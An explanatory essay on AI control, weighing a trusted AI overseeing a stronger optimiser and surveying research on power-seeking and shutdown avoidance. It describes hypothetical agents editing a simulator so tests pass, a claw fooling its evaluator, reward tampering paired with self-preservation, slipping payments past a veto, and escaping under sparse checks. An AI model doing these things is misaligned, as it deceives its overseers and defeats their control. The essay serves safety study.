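# Using an Aligned AI to Oversee a More Dangerous One

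## What does it mean to put an aligned AI in charge of a dangerous one?

One AI safety proposal is to get useful work out of a powerful AI that nobody fully trusts by giving authority over it to a second AI, whose builders believe it is safe. The second AI may well be weaker, but the first can affect the world only in ways the second allows. The informal picture is a safe "head" on top of a dangerous optimiser.

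Suppose a chemicals company installs an AI and instructs it to maximise profit. The AI studies the company's plants, contracts and markets, then proposes plans to merge two warehouses, switch a product line to a cheaper solvent, and spend spare cash on rented computing power so that it can plan better. A second AI, which the directors have good reason to think is on their side, stands between these plans and the company's bank accounts, valves and email. The warehouse plan is easy to judge. The solvent might be a sensible saving, or it might reach the groundwater in six years, a risk that the planning AI's instructions don't cover.

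The planning AI here is the *optimiser*. It has a *utility function*, a rule that gives each outcome a number, and it chooses whatever action makes the expected number largest. For an action a, it multiplies the utility u(o) of each possible outcome o by the probability of that outcome given a, and adds the results:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × u(o)

Suppose the solvent plan has a 90% chance of earning 10 million and a 10% chance of a net loss of 20 million, mostly from fines. Its expected profit is 9 − 2 = 7 million, so it beats a clean plan that is certain to earn 6 million. The poisoned water affects this calculation only through the fines.

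The *overseer* is the AI with authority over the optimiser. The arrangement depends on the overseer being *aligned*, meaning that it reliably tries to do what its human principals want, even when it could get away with doing otherwise. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, collects several definitions of misalignment, some based on an AI's goals and others on its behaviour. Thorstad also points out that an AI slightly too fond of people drinking green tea would count as misaligned under the goal-based definitions, so a perfect match of values is probably too strict a standard. It matters more that the overseer behaves well when unobserved. An overseer that behaves well only under observation would pass its tests and then fail at the job, because people want an overseer precisely where they cannot watch for themselves.

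The *capability gap* is how much better the optimiser is than the overseer at the tasks that matter for oversight. It depends heavily on skills such as predicting where a solvent will go or hiding a side effect on page 3,000 of a plan, and hardly at all on skill at writing advertisements.

### Danger without malice

The company's optimiser is dangerous, though not hostile to anyone, because "profit" doesn't capture everything the directors want. The danger grows as the optimiser becomes more competent.

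*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a hypothetical coding agent that maintains the software of an energy grid. The agent is rewarded for keeping outages low and passing periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. Then it edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. An agent acting at random would not do this damage, because it would struggle to get even one code change accepted. The designers could fix this loophole once they noticed it, but there are far too many possible loopholes to list in advance.

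*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a small error in an agent's values becomes more dangerous as the agent optimises more strongly. Two switches control two trains. People rate the four possible settings at 0.9 (both trains go straight), 0.7 and 0.4 (one train turns) and 0 (both turn and crash). The agent gives the first three settings the same ratings but rates the crash at 1.0. In one standard model of optimisation, if all settings start out equally likely, the probability of a setting x is proportional to e^(k·g(x)), where g is the agent's rating and k its optimising power. The probability of a crash is then about 31% at k = 1, 70% at k = 10 and more than 99% at k = 50.

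Cross and colleagues prove a general version for finite worlds. If people rate no state as perfect, then any error tolerance wide enough to let the agent misjudge a single state also admits some value function that drives human value to its minimum. The proof shows that such a function exists and that the test would fail to exclude it, but not that training would produce it.

In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro made a further argument, which applies whatever goal the optimiser has. According to the summary in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026), he held that any efficient goal-directed system will tend to improve its own efficiency, protect its goal from changes, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later named this *instrumental convergence*, because systems with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same intermediate ones.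 The blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* gives the example of a machine built to maximise paperclips. It will not help owners who now want staples instead, because it would make fewer paperclips if it switched to staples.

The chemicals company fits the pattern well, because more cash, computing power and years of operation all raise expected profit, and so do fewer refusals. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats human override as an obstacle for an agent whatever its goal, even if the agent has no dislike of humans. An overseer's refusal of a profitable plan lowers expected profit just as a strike or a broken pump does, so the optimiser has a reason to avoid refusals if it can.

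Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, makes the reasoning exact by treating an agent's position as the set of *lotteries* (probability distributions over outcomes) it can bring about. An agent that stays switched on can always do nothing, so, with a little idealisation, it can bring about every lottery it would have faced if switched off, and usually many more. The larger set is at least as good for every goal and better for some, so an agent with unknown goals is more likely than not to choose it. Gaining all-purpose resources such as money, energy and computing power comes close to a stronger case, in which the set grows in every direction and every agent prefers the larger set unless it is indifferent between all outcomes.

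Such an agent will also take risks to gain power. If it values its current position at 80, a more powerful one at 100, and failure at 0, it will try for the more powerful one whenever the chance of failure is below 20%.

Alexander Turner and colleagues had earlier proved a related theorem in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019). A simplified case illustrates the idea. Shutdown leads to one final state, while continued operation gives the agent a choice of three others. Across all the ways of assigning four different rewards to the four states, shutdown gets the highest reward in only a quarter. Turner and colleagues caution that learned behaviour is rarely optimal, and that the theorem does not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power.

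Thorstad's main objection is that an agent won't necessarily pursue something just because it would be useful. Money would serve many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even if escape were guaranteed, because other values weigh against it. Thorstad also argues that the counting argument can be made to favour harmless behaviour. If we replace the single shutdown state with a large network of states in which the agent counts sheep forever, the same theorem favours going there. If a sophisticated agent would not be swayed by the number of these added states, then counting states is not a good guide to what it would do.

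The sheep example seriously weakens the counting argument. It weakens Tarsney's argument less, because his compares sets of lotteries over outcomes, so redescribing one harmless outcome as many makes no difference. The bank example is less convincing when applied to a pure maximiser, which has only the scruples in its utility function, and the company put only profit there. But real AI systems may not resemble pure maximisers. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to suppose that it was superintelligent with the sole aim of curing cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. A chatbot's answer to a hypothetical is weak evidence about what a stronger agent would do, but it does show that an AI given a crude instruction need not ignore moral limits.

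Tarsney adds that many pairs of options cannot be ranked by power without knowing something about the agent's goals. The power-seeking argument predicts most about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, and rather little about agents constrained by rivals of similar strength. For a profit maximiser in a crowded market, with regulators and competitors who have their own AIs, trying to seize control may not be profitable. The optimiser is therefore best treated as a hard case to design against, and it is a poor description of today's language models.

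Marklund and colleagues conclude that a fixed outcome-based objective is safe only if something limits the agent's capability, and they show that with the right limit the agent can still be of some use. An overseer instead limits the effects that the agent's search can have on the world, without limiting how hard the agent searches.

### Four kinds of authority

The simplest authority an overseer can have is a veto. A *gate* is an overseer, or part of one, that approves or blocks each proposed action before it takes effect. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a guardrail of this kind, in which a trustworthy AI estimates the probability that an action will cause various harms and allows or blocks it according to people's tolerance for risk. In the company, the overseer puts the solvent plan's chance of causing contamination at 3%.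 The directors have said they will accept 0.1%, so the overseer blocks the plan.

A gate needs to predict what a given plan would do, and it needs a *safety specification*, a statement of which outcomes count as unacceptable that is precise enough to check actions against. It does not need to know how to run a chemicals business. It can err by approving a harmful action (a *false pass*) or by blocking a harmless one (a *false alarm*). Blocking everything would eliminate false passes but bankrupt the company. A veto does not change the optimiser's objective, so the optimiser will next propose the most profitable plan that it expects the gate to approve.

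An overseer can instead set the optimiser's reward, which determines what it maximises. The company's overseer would replace raw profit with a score that marks plans down for contaminated water, injured workers and similar harms. It would do this during training or before the search for plans begins, so it would need much broader knowledge than a gate that judges one plan at a time. The reward has to rank outcomes nobody has yet imagined, because the optimiser will pursue whichever outcome scores highest. The railway example now applies to the overseer's own scoring, and one badly misjudged outcome may be enough to cause the same kind of failure. The scoring is also vulnerable to *reward tampering*, which Bengio and colleagues describe as an AI seizing the mechanism that issues its reward. They note that where this is feasible, tampering combined with self-preservation is the optimal way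 to maximise reward.

In a *wrapper*, the overseer does the acting and calls the stronger system as a tool. The forum post *Aligned AI as a wrapper around an LLM* sketches a small aligned AI that handles all contact with the world and decides when to consult a large language model (LLM), a system trained to predict text. The company's overseer would run the business itself. It might ask what a change of solvent would save, get a figure and some reasoning back, and then decide whether to make the change. Because nothing happens without the overseer, it must know at every step which questions to ask and how far to believe the answers. The post gives no method for training the wrapper, only the hope that a smaller system working through text will be easier to align. The overseer's job is harder if the stronger system is a utility maximiser instead of a text predictor. Answering is then the only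 action open to the maximiser, so it will give whichever answer leads to the most profit, true or not.

The last kind of authority is certification. After a few years the optimiser's plans become too advanced for the overseer to check, and the directors ask the overseer to vet a somewhat stronger AI to replace it. If that AI later vets a stronger one again, the result is *nested oversight*, a chain in which each trusted system checks a slightly stronger successor. A commenter on the wrapper post describes the requirement that system A build system B, one step smarter, and that B stay aligned with both A and the humans. The certifier acts once per generation, before the candidate holds any power. It needs to know how the candidate would behave in situations neither of them has met, which it can't learn from any single plan. A certifier's mistake lets the wrong system certify the next one,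 whereas a gate's mistake lets through one bad plan.

These powers combine. A company could have its overseer set the reward and also veto whatever plans come out.

### What every version needs

The overseer has to be aligned, however much authority it has. If it isn't, the directors have two AIs to worry about and have put one in charge of the other.

The overseer also has to tell harmful from harmless, at least among the plans, outcomes, answers or successors it reviews. The capability gap makes this hard, and closing the gap can undermine the first condition, that the overseer itself is aligned. Another commenter on the wrapper post argued that an overseer cannot steer a stronger system if it cannot follow what that system is doing, but that if its builders raise it to superhuman ability, they face the original alignment problem again with the overseer. The same commenter still thought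 the idea could help gain time at slightly higher levels of capability.

The overseer's decisions must also take effect. A payment it blocks must not go out, the score it issues must be the one the optimiser maximises, a wrapper must be the only route to the outside, and a rejected successor must stay off. This depends more on the passwords, network connections and legal powers around the overseer than on the overseer itself. Even an aligned and perceptive gate can't stop a payment if the optimiser can still send it through an old login to the payments system.

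## If a strong aligned AI exists, why run the dangerous one?

An overseer that can follow the optimiser's plans, foresee the poisoned groundwater and detect every trick might be able to run the chemicals company itself, so the directors could leave the optimiser switched off. If the overseer can't do all that, the optimiser may get a harmful plan past it, and the directors should still leave the optimiser switched off. So the design looks either unnecessary or unsafe. Anyone defending it has to show that an overseer can restrain the optimiser while the optimiser still has something to contribute.

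In notes from 2024, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote that people who already had fully superintelligent AIs they could trust might use those instead. (A superintelligent AI is vastly better than any human expert at almost every cognitive task.) But he added that overseeing work may be less risky than doing it, so people might trust a system to oversee the work but not to do it. The company's overseer could do much less harm by vetoing plans than by running the whole business.

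### What the optimiser adds

The optimiser may be better at chemistry than the overseer, or just cheaper to run. Lower cost could be reason enough to use it, because finding a good plan can mean searching through many bad ones. Suppose, for illustration, that the optimiser considers 10,000 plans for each one it proposes, at $1 per plan, and that the overseer costs $100 per plan. The whole search would cost $1,000,000 if the overseer did it. If the overseer only checks the optimiser's proposal, the total is $10,100, so oversight adds 1%. The saving depends on checking a plan being much less work than finding it, which is true of some kinds of work and doubtful for others.

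Carlsmith argues in *Controlling the options AIs can pursue* (2025), a revision of the notes, that trusted AI labour can be useful without being competitive. Even occasional access to superintelligent help that is slow and expensive but trustworthy would be a big advantage, just as a few hours of a human expert's time are valuable when the expert is more capable than the AI under review.

### How much more would an aligned version cost?

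Nobody would need to pair an aligned overseer with a dangerous optimiser if builders could easily align the optimiser. Some years before Carlsmith's notes, Paul Christiano, Jessica Taylor and Wei Dai, who all write on AI safety, argued online about whether this is possible. By Taylor's account, Christiano reasoned that safety researchers are a small minority of AI researchers, so they probably won't invent a technology that beats the mainstream one. He thought they should look at why an unaligned system is capable and try to build an aligned system that is capable for the same reason. If they can't, they should look for a fundamental obstacle that explains why.

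Dai asked whether Christiano wanted a transformation that would work on any AI for a fixed amount of extra effort, and thought it obvious that none exists. Christiano had a weaker goal. For a given research programme, he wanted a recipe that takes its hardware, model designs and training algorithms and produces a benign AI, one that isn't trying to do anything bad, that can compete with the programme's own AI. The extra effort should grow more slowly than the programme does. If it grew with the square root of the programme's size, for example, a programme of 100 units would need 10 more (10%), and a programme of 10,000 units would need 100 more (1%). Christiano suspected that some programmes have such a recipe and others don't. If he could demonstrate that a programme had none, he expected he could convince people to treat it with care.

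Dai doubted that AI could be aligned with so little overhead, because human values are complicated and an AI with a human controller or a process for working out human values at its core is harder to design, maintain and secure than a paperclip maximiser. Dai also argued that alignment methods might not combine. Even if one method worked for technique A and another for technique B, somebody could join the two techniques into a stronger AI that has no efficient aligned version. Christiano planned to handle A, then B, then whichever combinations people seemed likely to deploy. When another commenter predicted a strong trade-off between safety and performance, Christiano replied that overheads of 0.1% and 1000% both seemed quite plausible, though he guessed that the overhead would grow more slowly than the system.

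Taylor thought that researchers would learn something even if they failed. They might find that every aligned version of an algorithm was weaker than the original because it left out some source of the original's power, and that each fix revealed another omission. If they had good reasons to think this would never end, they would have something close to the fundamental obstacle that Christiano had in mind.

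Neither Christiano nor Dai had measurements of the overhead. Christiano was describing a research goal, and Dai was reasoning from a general expectation that complexity is expensive. But the chemicals company's decision depends on the size of the overhead. The directors should pay for the aligned version and not run the pair if the overhead is 1%. An overhead of 1000% gives them a reason to want the optimiser, but it also means they get a weaker overseer for their money. The overseer in the cost example could be a hundred times as expensive only because it checked one plan in 10,000.

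### Can anything weaker hold a superintelligence?

Spending more on oversight won't help if the overseer can't recognise a harmful plan, however long it looks. Carlsmith regards "superhuman strategies" as the central difficulty in restraining advanced AI. These are ways of gaining power that people could not have thought of beforehand, or could not recognise as harmful as they happened.

In the 2024 notes he named a pessimistic conclusion that people draw from this, the "need SI-agent to stop SI-agent" hypothesis, which is that only a superintelligent (SI) agent can prevent another from gaining a decisive advantage over everyone else. If so, the directors' overseer would have to be a superintelligent agent too. If it were aligned, they would have much less need of the optimiser. If it weren't, the two systems might be able to take over together, and preventing them from coordinating would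 probably be hard.

Carlsmith found the hypothesis worryingly plausible, but he gave several ways it could be false. Agents somewhat less intelligent than the optimiser may help a lot, particularly if they are far above human level in one relevant skill, such as computer security. AI systems that aren't agents, or ordinary tools whose properties people can verify, could do some of the work. In some contests, defence is easier than attack. And two misaligned agents may need a private channel to coordinate, which their operators might be able to block.

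Carlsmith was relatively optimistic about overseers only slightly less intelligent than the system they watch, if people invest enough in them. The company could run a thousand copies of its overseer and let them spend a week reviewing a plan that took the optimiser a minute. It could also slip in fake plans to test the optimiser's reactions. The optimiser can't practise, because it may not get another attempt once the overseer catches it. Carlsmith called this an intuition and acknowledged that attack might still be easier than defence.

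The 2025 revision is more specific about the kind of help needed. Carlsmith expects that robustly restraining a superintelligence will take superhuman work, but thinks a suitable arrangement of weaker or more specialised AIs could do it, perhaps with some people involved. He thinks restraining a superintelligence without any trustworthy help of this kind looks extremely challenging, and he advises a lot of scepticism towards any safety plan that depends on doing so. He is most hopeful about restraining earlier and weaker AIs, whose labour could then go into learning how to give later ones safe motives. On this view, an overseer and a restrained optimiser are useful for a while, but people should stop relying mainly on the restraint before the optimiser becomes superintelligent.

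An overseer that misses most attempts at misbehaviour can still deter some of them. Carlsmith notes that making misbehaviour harder can affect an AI's incentives even when it doesn't close off every option. A weak overseer works best on an agent that is already doing well by its own standards. The agent in the previous section would try for more power only if the chance of failure was below 20%, so an overseer that catches one attempt in four would deter it. But an agent that values its current position only a fifth as much as the more powerful position, with failure again worth 0, will try unless the overseer catches more than 80% of attempts.

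### Systems that are already running

So far the directors have been free to leave the optimiser off, but often nobody will have that choice. Carlsmith points to the incentive to build more capable agents before someone else does, and to the variety of actors who might proceed unsafely. A competitor may already be running an optimiser, and won't shut it down just because a safer AI exists elsewhere.

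An overseer can help here, but only if somebody gives it authority. It can't block a competitor's payments unless the competitor, its bank or a government connects the overseer to them. Otherwise an aligned AI has to work from outside, for instance by monitoring computing use around the world for signs of rogue activity. Carlsmith counts this as oversight too, but he is generally more interested in local oversight because it has fewer variables to control. So the fact that dangerous systems will exist anyway is a good reason to build strong defensive AIs, but a weaker reason to use this design, which needs the dangerous system's owner to cooperate.

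People could also supervise the optimiser themselves and avoid having to trust an overseer. But people are slow, and there aren't enough of them. Carlsmith imagines an AI that needs five bad actions to escape its developer's control, when only one action in a thousand is checked at random. The chance that nobody checks any of the five is 0.999⁵, or about 99.5%. If the escape takes a thousand actions, the same rate of checking has about a 63% chance of catching at least one. Even then, the check can't prevent the escape if the AI finishes in two minutes and the reviewer doesn't look until the next morning.

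In 2022 Jaan Tallinn and Richard Ngo argued that human supervision would fall short even for a much milder kind of AI. They wanted AIs to be delegates, which carry out tasks on request and have no lasting goals beyond those tasks. Users would keep reporting the AIs' mistakes. But training can take billions of steps, far more than people can judge, and experts in chess and Go already have trouble telling an AI's blunders from its brilliant moves. An AI may also learn to mislead whoever is scoring it. In one experiment, a person was supposed to reward an AI for grasping a ball with a robotic claw, but the AI learned to place the claw between the camera and the ball so that it only appeared to grasp it. Tallinn and Ngo also point to the Flash Crash of 2010, when fairly simple trading algorithms sent share prices plunging within minutes.

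Their answer is to have AI do some of the supervising. The supervisor could be a tool, such as a reward model, which is a program that learns to imitate people's evaluations of AI behaviour. It could also be another AI delegate, though they considered this speculative. The tool largely avoids the dilemma, because a reward model isn't a candidate for the directors to hire to run the company. It still needs people, though. In early experiments, once humans stopped supplying new judgements, the AIs eventually found undesirable behaviour that the reward model still scored highly.

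People are slow, which is a strong argument that some AI has to help supervise fast systems. It doesn't follow that the supervisor has to be a general-purpose agent, let alone one that could do the optimiser's job.

### A lower bar for success

Whether the pair is worth having also depends on what people want from it. Carlsmith's *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* (2025) sets two goals for people, which are to avoid losing control, meaning that rogue AIs don't become the dominant actors on the planet, and to gain access to the main benefits of superintelligence. These goals set a much lower bar than building an AI that anyone would be happy to give unlimited power.

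According to *What is it to solve the alignment problem? (Notes)*, the 2024 draft of Carlsmith's essay, people could count the alignment problem as solved if they controlled their superintelligences and got useful work out of them, even if the systems never shared human values. A restrained optimiser could therefore qualify. If people could use it safely only for a limited job such as mathematical research, Carlsmith would say they had "handled" the problem but not solved it. That would be fine too, as long as the other benefits of superintelligence came from somewhere else.

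But the lower bar also makes it easier to manage without the optimiser. The 2024 notes suggest that large numbers of fast AIs, each only somewhat smarter than a person, could provide many of the benefits of superintelligence and would probably be safer. An aligned overseer might be this sort of AI, and the company could run ten thousand copies of it. They would not have to keep pace with the world's most reckless competitor. Carlsmith asks only that safe methods be competitive enough to prevent a loss of control, given the competition that exists. He would also accept giving up some of the benefits, or waiting longer for them, if safety required it.

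The lower bar may also apply to the overseer's motives. In a November 2025 episode of *Joe Carlsmith Audio*, Carlsmith argues that AIs with alien motivations can still follow instructions safely on the inputs that matter. If so, the directors need an overseer that does its job reliably, even if it doesn't otherwise resemble a good person.

### The pair against the overseer alone

A rough calculation shows how much extra value the optimiser has to provide. All the numbers are invented. Suppose that the overseer is aligned with probability 0.7 and that, if it is aligned, it holds the optimiser with probability 0.8. The pair is then safe with probability 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. The overseer working alone is safe with probability 0.7. Let B be the value of what both systems produce together if all goes well, A the value of what the overseer produces alone, and L the loss if things go wrong. The expected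 values are:

Pair: 0.56 B − 0.44 L

Overseer alone: 0.7 A − 0.3 L

The pair is better only if

0.56 B − 0.7 A > 0.14 L

or, after dividing by 0.56, if B is greater than 1.25 A + 0.25 L. Say the overseer alone would earn the company 100 million. If a failure costs 200 million, the pair has to earn more than 175 million to be the better choice. If a failure costs 1 billion, it has to earn more than 375 million.

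But with a loss of 1 billion, the overseer alone has an expected value of −230 million, so the directors would do better to run neither system. Running both is better than running neither only if the pair earns more than about 786 million. When the possible loss is human extinction, no ordinary profit comes close to making up for it at these odds.

The overseer's 0.7 chance of being aligned matters less to the choice between the pair and the lone overseer than one might expect. If h is the probability that an aligned overseer holds the optimiser, the condition becomes

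B > A/h + L(1 − h)/h

and the 0.7 has disappeared. The calculation assumes that a misaligned overseer causes the same loss with or without the optimiser, so that risk is equal on both sides. If h rises from 0.8 to 0.99, the amount the pair has to earn in the 1 billion case falls from 375 million to about 111 million.

The assumption of equal risk could be wrong in either direction. A misaligned overseer might be too weak to do much damage alone but disastrous as the only check on a powerful optimiser, which would count against the pair. But oversight may be the less risky job, as Carlsmith remarks, which would count in the pair's favour. Suppose the overseer is safe with probability 0.9 when it can only approve or block plans, and 0.7 when it manages the whole company. The pair is then safe with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, slightly better than 0.7 for the overseer alone.

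The calculation also changes if the optimiser is already running and nobody can switch it off. Suppose it has a 30% chance of staying harmless without oversight. An overseer that raises this to 56% cuts the chance of disaster from 70% to 44%. The overseer would be worth adding even if the directors would have been foolish to build the same pair from scratch.

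## Is the overseer easier to align than the system it oversees?

In the calculation above, the overseer had a 0.7 chance of being aligned. The directors need a reason to accept a figure like that for the overseer when they wouldn't accept it for the optimiser. The overseer might be easier to align because it is smaller, or because its builders only have to get one part of it right.

### A small AI in charge of a large one

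The wrapper proposal came out of a failed idea for making a predictive model safe just by choosing the text it learns from. *Are extrapolation-based AIs alignable?*, an earlier post by the same author, considered this idea. It seemed hard because a bad actor could ask the model for anything dangerous in the text, such as instructions for building a nuclear weapon. A model that only continues text can't determine what it may share, when, or with whom, so the author concluded that it needs a good operator. *Aligned AI as a wrapper around an LLM* suggests that the operator could be a second, smaller AI, the wrapper.

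The LLM answers the company's questions about solvents. Builders would train it purely to predict text and do all the alignment training on the wrapper.

The author hopes this would be easier because the wrapper is small and works through text, which people can also read. But people may learn less from that text as models improve. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that a team at Anthropic that studies what happens inside neural networks is concerned that more of a model's thinking now takes place internally. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The wrapper's builders could still read the LLM's answer about the solvent, but they would know less about how the LLM arrived at it.

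A small AI may also know too little about human values to judge the answer. The author proposed that the wrapper get this knowledge from the LLM, which was trained on a great deal of human writing about right and wrong. The wrapper would learn to retrieve it using words such as "good", "Bertrand Russell" or "CEV" (coherent extrapolated volition, roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer). The author also guessed that the wrapper would not become a powerful AI itself, because with the LLM always available it would have little need to develop its own intelligence.

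That guess might be wrong. If a cleverer wrapper gets better results out of the same LLM, training that rewards good results will make the wrapper cleverer. The post can't settle this because it has no training method to test.

The author also accepted that the LLM might take over the wrapper. A large model could contain a *mesa-optimiser*, a goal-seeking process that arises unintentionally during training. If the wrapper's question about solvents happened to set off such a process, the answer might serve that process's goal. The author didn't know how real this danger was, and suggested that researchers first find mesa-optimisers in the lab and then train the wrapper not to call on them.

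The proposal depends on the LLM being mainly a predictor of text, but developers now also train their models heavily by *reinforcement learning*, which rewards a model for the results it gets. The essay *Foom & Doom 2* argues that today's LLMs are easy to make helpful and honest because most of their competent behaviour comes from imitating people. It predicts that future AIs will instead get their competence from reinforcement learning and will treat humans as a resource to manipulate. If that is right, the LLM's account of human values, which the wrapper relies on, will be least trustworthy when the LLM is most powerful.

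### One step beyond human ability

The commenter who objected that a wrapper must either fail to understand a stronger system or become superhuman described two ways people could lose track of what a system is doing. A brilliant, scheming model might deliberately slip harmful actions past them. Or the model might be part of competitive and economic systems that nobody understands well enough to judge. For instance, it may be harmless for one company on a river to switch to a cheap solvent, but disastrous if they all do. A wrapper that examines one purchase at a time could miss this even if the LLM is honest.

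In reply, the author proposed a more modest goal. People may need to take only one step, to an AI smarter and faster than the best human researchers, and a wrapper may stay manageable for that long. If that AI cares about alignment as much as people do, it can handle later steps, which would make it the start of a chain of nested oversight.

Another commenter thought that caring as much as people do was the problem, since people are already racing to build more capable systems, and that the first human-level AIs might give in to the same pressure faster. The author expected these AIs to coordinate more easily than human researchers because they would be fewer and smarter. The commenter replied that an AI needn't be smarter than a person to build a dangerous successor, and that the many people instructing such AIs would have to coordinate too.

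The commenter's argument is stronger, because a developer can run as many copies of an AI as its computers allow. But the author's lower target is still useful to the chemicals company. Its directors only need an overseer that is aligned at the level of intelligence where they run it, and they can choose not to make it smarter.

### The captain and the crew

Another comment on the post compares the wrapper to the *critic* in reinforcement learning. In a common design, one part proposes actions and another, the critic, estimates how well they will turn out. Training then makes the first part favour actions the critic rates highly. The commenter thought human brains may work in a similar way, and advised builders to "align the captain, not the crew". The captain should be able to use the crew's intelligence without giving the crew much say in decisions.

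This would leave even less to align than the wrapper proposal does. The company's critic would only need to score solvent plans that a large planning network produces, without talking to managers or writing orders.

Chess programs show that the division can work. In Deep Blue, IBM's 1990s chess computer, people wrote the function that scored each position, using the number of pieces on each side and some judgements about their placement. A separate search looked for moves that led to high scores. The designers knew the rules and exactly what counted as winning. Nobody can define a good outcome for a chemicals company that precisely, so its critic would have to learn from examples and would make mistakes.

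As in the railway example, a stronger search makes such mistakes more dangerous. Suppose the critic badly overrates one plan in 10,000, and gives each of these plans a higher score than any honest plan. If the planner considers 100 plans and picks the one with the highest score, the chance that it picks an overrated plan is about 1%. With an equally accurate critic, the chance rises to 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%, if the planner considers 10,000 plans, and to more than 99.99% if it considers 100,000.

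Builders can reduce the problem by penalising plans that differ too much from those of an earlier, trusted system, but they then lose some of the unusual plans that made the planner worth having. Being small doesn't make a critic easy to align, because it has to judge correctly even the strangest plans the planner can find.

### Are goals and ability separate parts?

Aligning only the overseer assumes that an AI's goals are in one part of it and its abilities in another. This is true of a textbook utility maximiser, in which a planner predicts each plan's outcome and a separate utility function scores it. If the utility function measured profit, somebody could replace it with one that counts litres of clean groundwater and leave the rest of the program unchanged.

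But if every AI worked like this, the overseer would be harder to justify. Its builders could copy its aligned utility function into the optimiser and have a powerful aligned AI that needed no supervision. The overseer would still be useful if its values were accurate enough to rule out bad plans but not accurate enough for an optimiser to maximise. It would then be easier to align because ruling out bad plans requires less accurate values.

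The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that nobody could build the textbook maximiser for a complicated real-world goal, because nobody could write its utility function in advance. Suppose the goal is to maximise paperclips. If the function counts the paperclips visible to the machine's cameras, the machine should keep looking at paperclips, because any it looks away from no longer count. If the function instead uses the machine's internal model of the world, the designers must know how that model will represent a paperclip, even after the machine has learned new things and reorganised its knowledge. Millidge concludes that a capable agent will have to learn its utility function from examples, probably using the same kind of network it uses for everything else.

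Millidge finds this partly encouraging, because learned goals should carry over to new situations about as well as learned abilities do, and people could correct them later with more data. A planner that pushed its learned utility function too far would act incoherently rather than competently pursue some alien goal. That last point shouldn't reassure the directors much, though, because an incoherent plan for a chemical plant can still poison a river. Millidge also acknowledges that an agent whose goals come from data may learn the wrong ones, or drift from the right ones as it gains experience.

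nostalgebraist (2022), in *wrapper-minds are the enemy*, reaches a similar view by thinking about people. (A "wrapper-mind" is the textbook maximiser, with a fixed goal wrapped around its planning. It has nothing to do with the aligned wrapper discussed above.) Parents may say that they love their child unconditionally, but they would not love the same atoms after the child's death, or the same body if a machine had turned the child's mind into Napoleon's. Most parents have never considered the Napoleon machine. When they do, they learn something about what they value. nostalgebraist argues that values have to be open to revision in this way, as beliefs are, or they could not be about anything in the world.

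An overseer would need the same openness. Suppose it learns that a solvent breaks down into a compound nobody had considered a pollutant. If it relied on a fixed list of contaminants, it would approve the solvent. To object, it has to connect its values with what it has just learned, so its builders can't perfect a small set of values and leave the chemistry entirely to another system.

In the comments on the essay, a user called lc described a program that closely resembles the wrapper proposal. The program is a few lines long, and it repeatedly asks an oracle which action will lead to the most paperclips, then takes that action. Quintin Pope agreed that this would work if the oracle already knew how to pursue any goal it was given, but doubted that goals are so easy to separate from the search for good plans. Pope expects that training a system to pursue many goals well will produce a system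 that has many goals, and that training it on a single goal will produce one that pursues rough substitutes for that goal, much as humans pursue many things besides reproduction. The wrapper proposal replaces lc's loop with an aligned AI and the oracle with an LLM, so by Pope's reasoning the LLM may have goals of its own.

Vladimir Nesov gave nostalgebraist the standard reply, that human values may just be a more complicated fixed goal. Arguments about consistent decision-making suggest that advanced AIs will end up with fixed goals, or build other AIs that have them, even if they start without them. Another commenter, TurnTrout, saw little evidence for this and pointed out that nobody had observed a trained network with a single goal active in every situation. Donald Hobson made a different objection, that most minds with changeable goals would not change them in the thoughtful way that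 people sometimes do. His example is a paperclip maximiser that switches to staples if it ever sees a walrus wearing a hat.

Hobson's point matters most for the overseer. Learned, revisable values let an overseer respond sensibly to a new pollutant, but it could also revise them for bad reasons, which the optimiser may be able to supply. An overseer that only predicts harm might avoid part of this problem, because it doesn't need goals of its own.

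### Does good behaviour at low ability mean much?

The builders could try to settle the question by testing the overseer. Wei Dai and Paul Christiano, who disagreed about how much builders would have to give up to align an AI, also disagreed about how much such tests would prove. Christiano asked Dai to imagine working for a superintelligent alien with very different values, and thought a person could serve the alien's interests nearly as well as their own.

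Dai agreed, up to a point. As long as Dai was no smarter than the alien, Dai would do nothing the alien might find terrible and would leave the alien in control of its own resources. But if the alien came to trust Dai and upgraded Dai's mind, Dai's earlier good behaviour, though sincere, would be a poor guide to what came later. Dai might build a detailed model of the alien's values, decide that the model was as good as the alien itself, and start using the resources directly. If the model was wrong on some fine point of the alien's philosophy, the result could be disastrous. Dai might also become clever enough to stumble on a flaw in the alien's system of control.

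Christiano replied that a smarter assistant should make fewer such mistakes. It could explain the risk of acting boldly, and the alien would presumably reward it for being careful. A slightly weaker version of the assistant would also usually notice a flaw before any version could exploit it. Christiano agreed that theory and testing could not remove all the risk, but didn't see why it should be greater for this kind of AI than for others. Dai remained very reluctant to give any such system superhuman abilities, however well it had done in tests.

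Christiano's reply works best when abilities grow slowly and the weaker versions are honest about what they notice. Dai's worry gives the directors a reason to keep the overseer at the capability level where they tested it, but that level depends on what the overseer can consult. A wrapper that can consult a very capable LLM is much more capable than the same wrapper alone, so tests of the wrapper alone are weak evidence of how the pair will behave. If the directors upgrade the LLM, they also give the wrapper new abilities, even if they don't change the wrapper itself.

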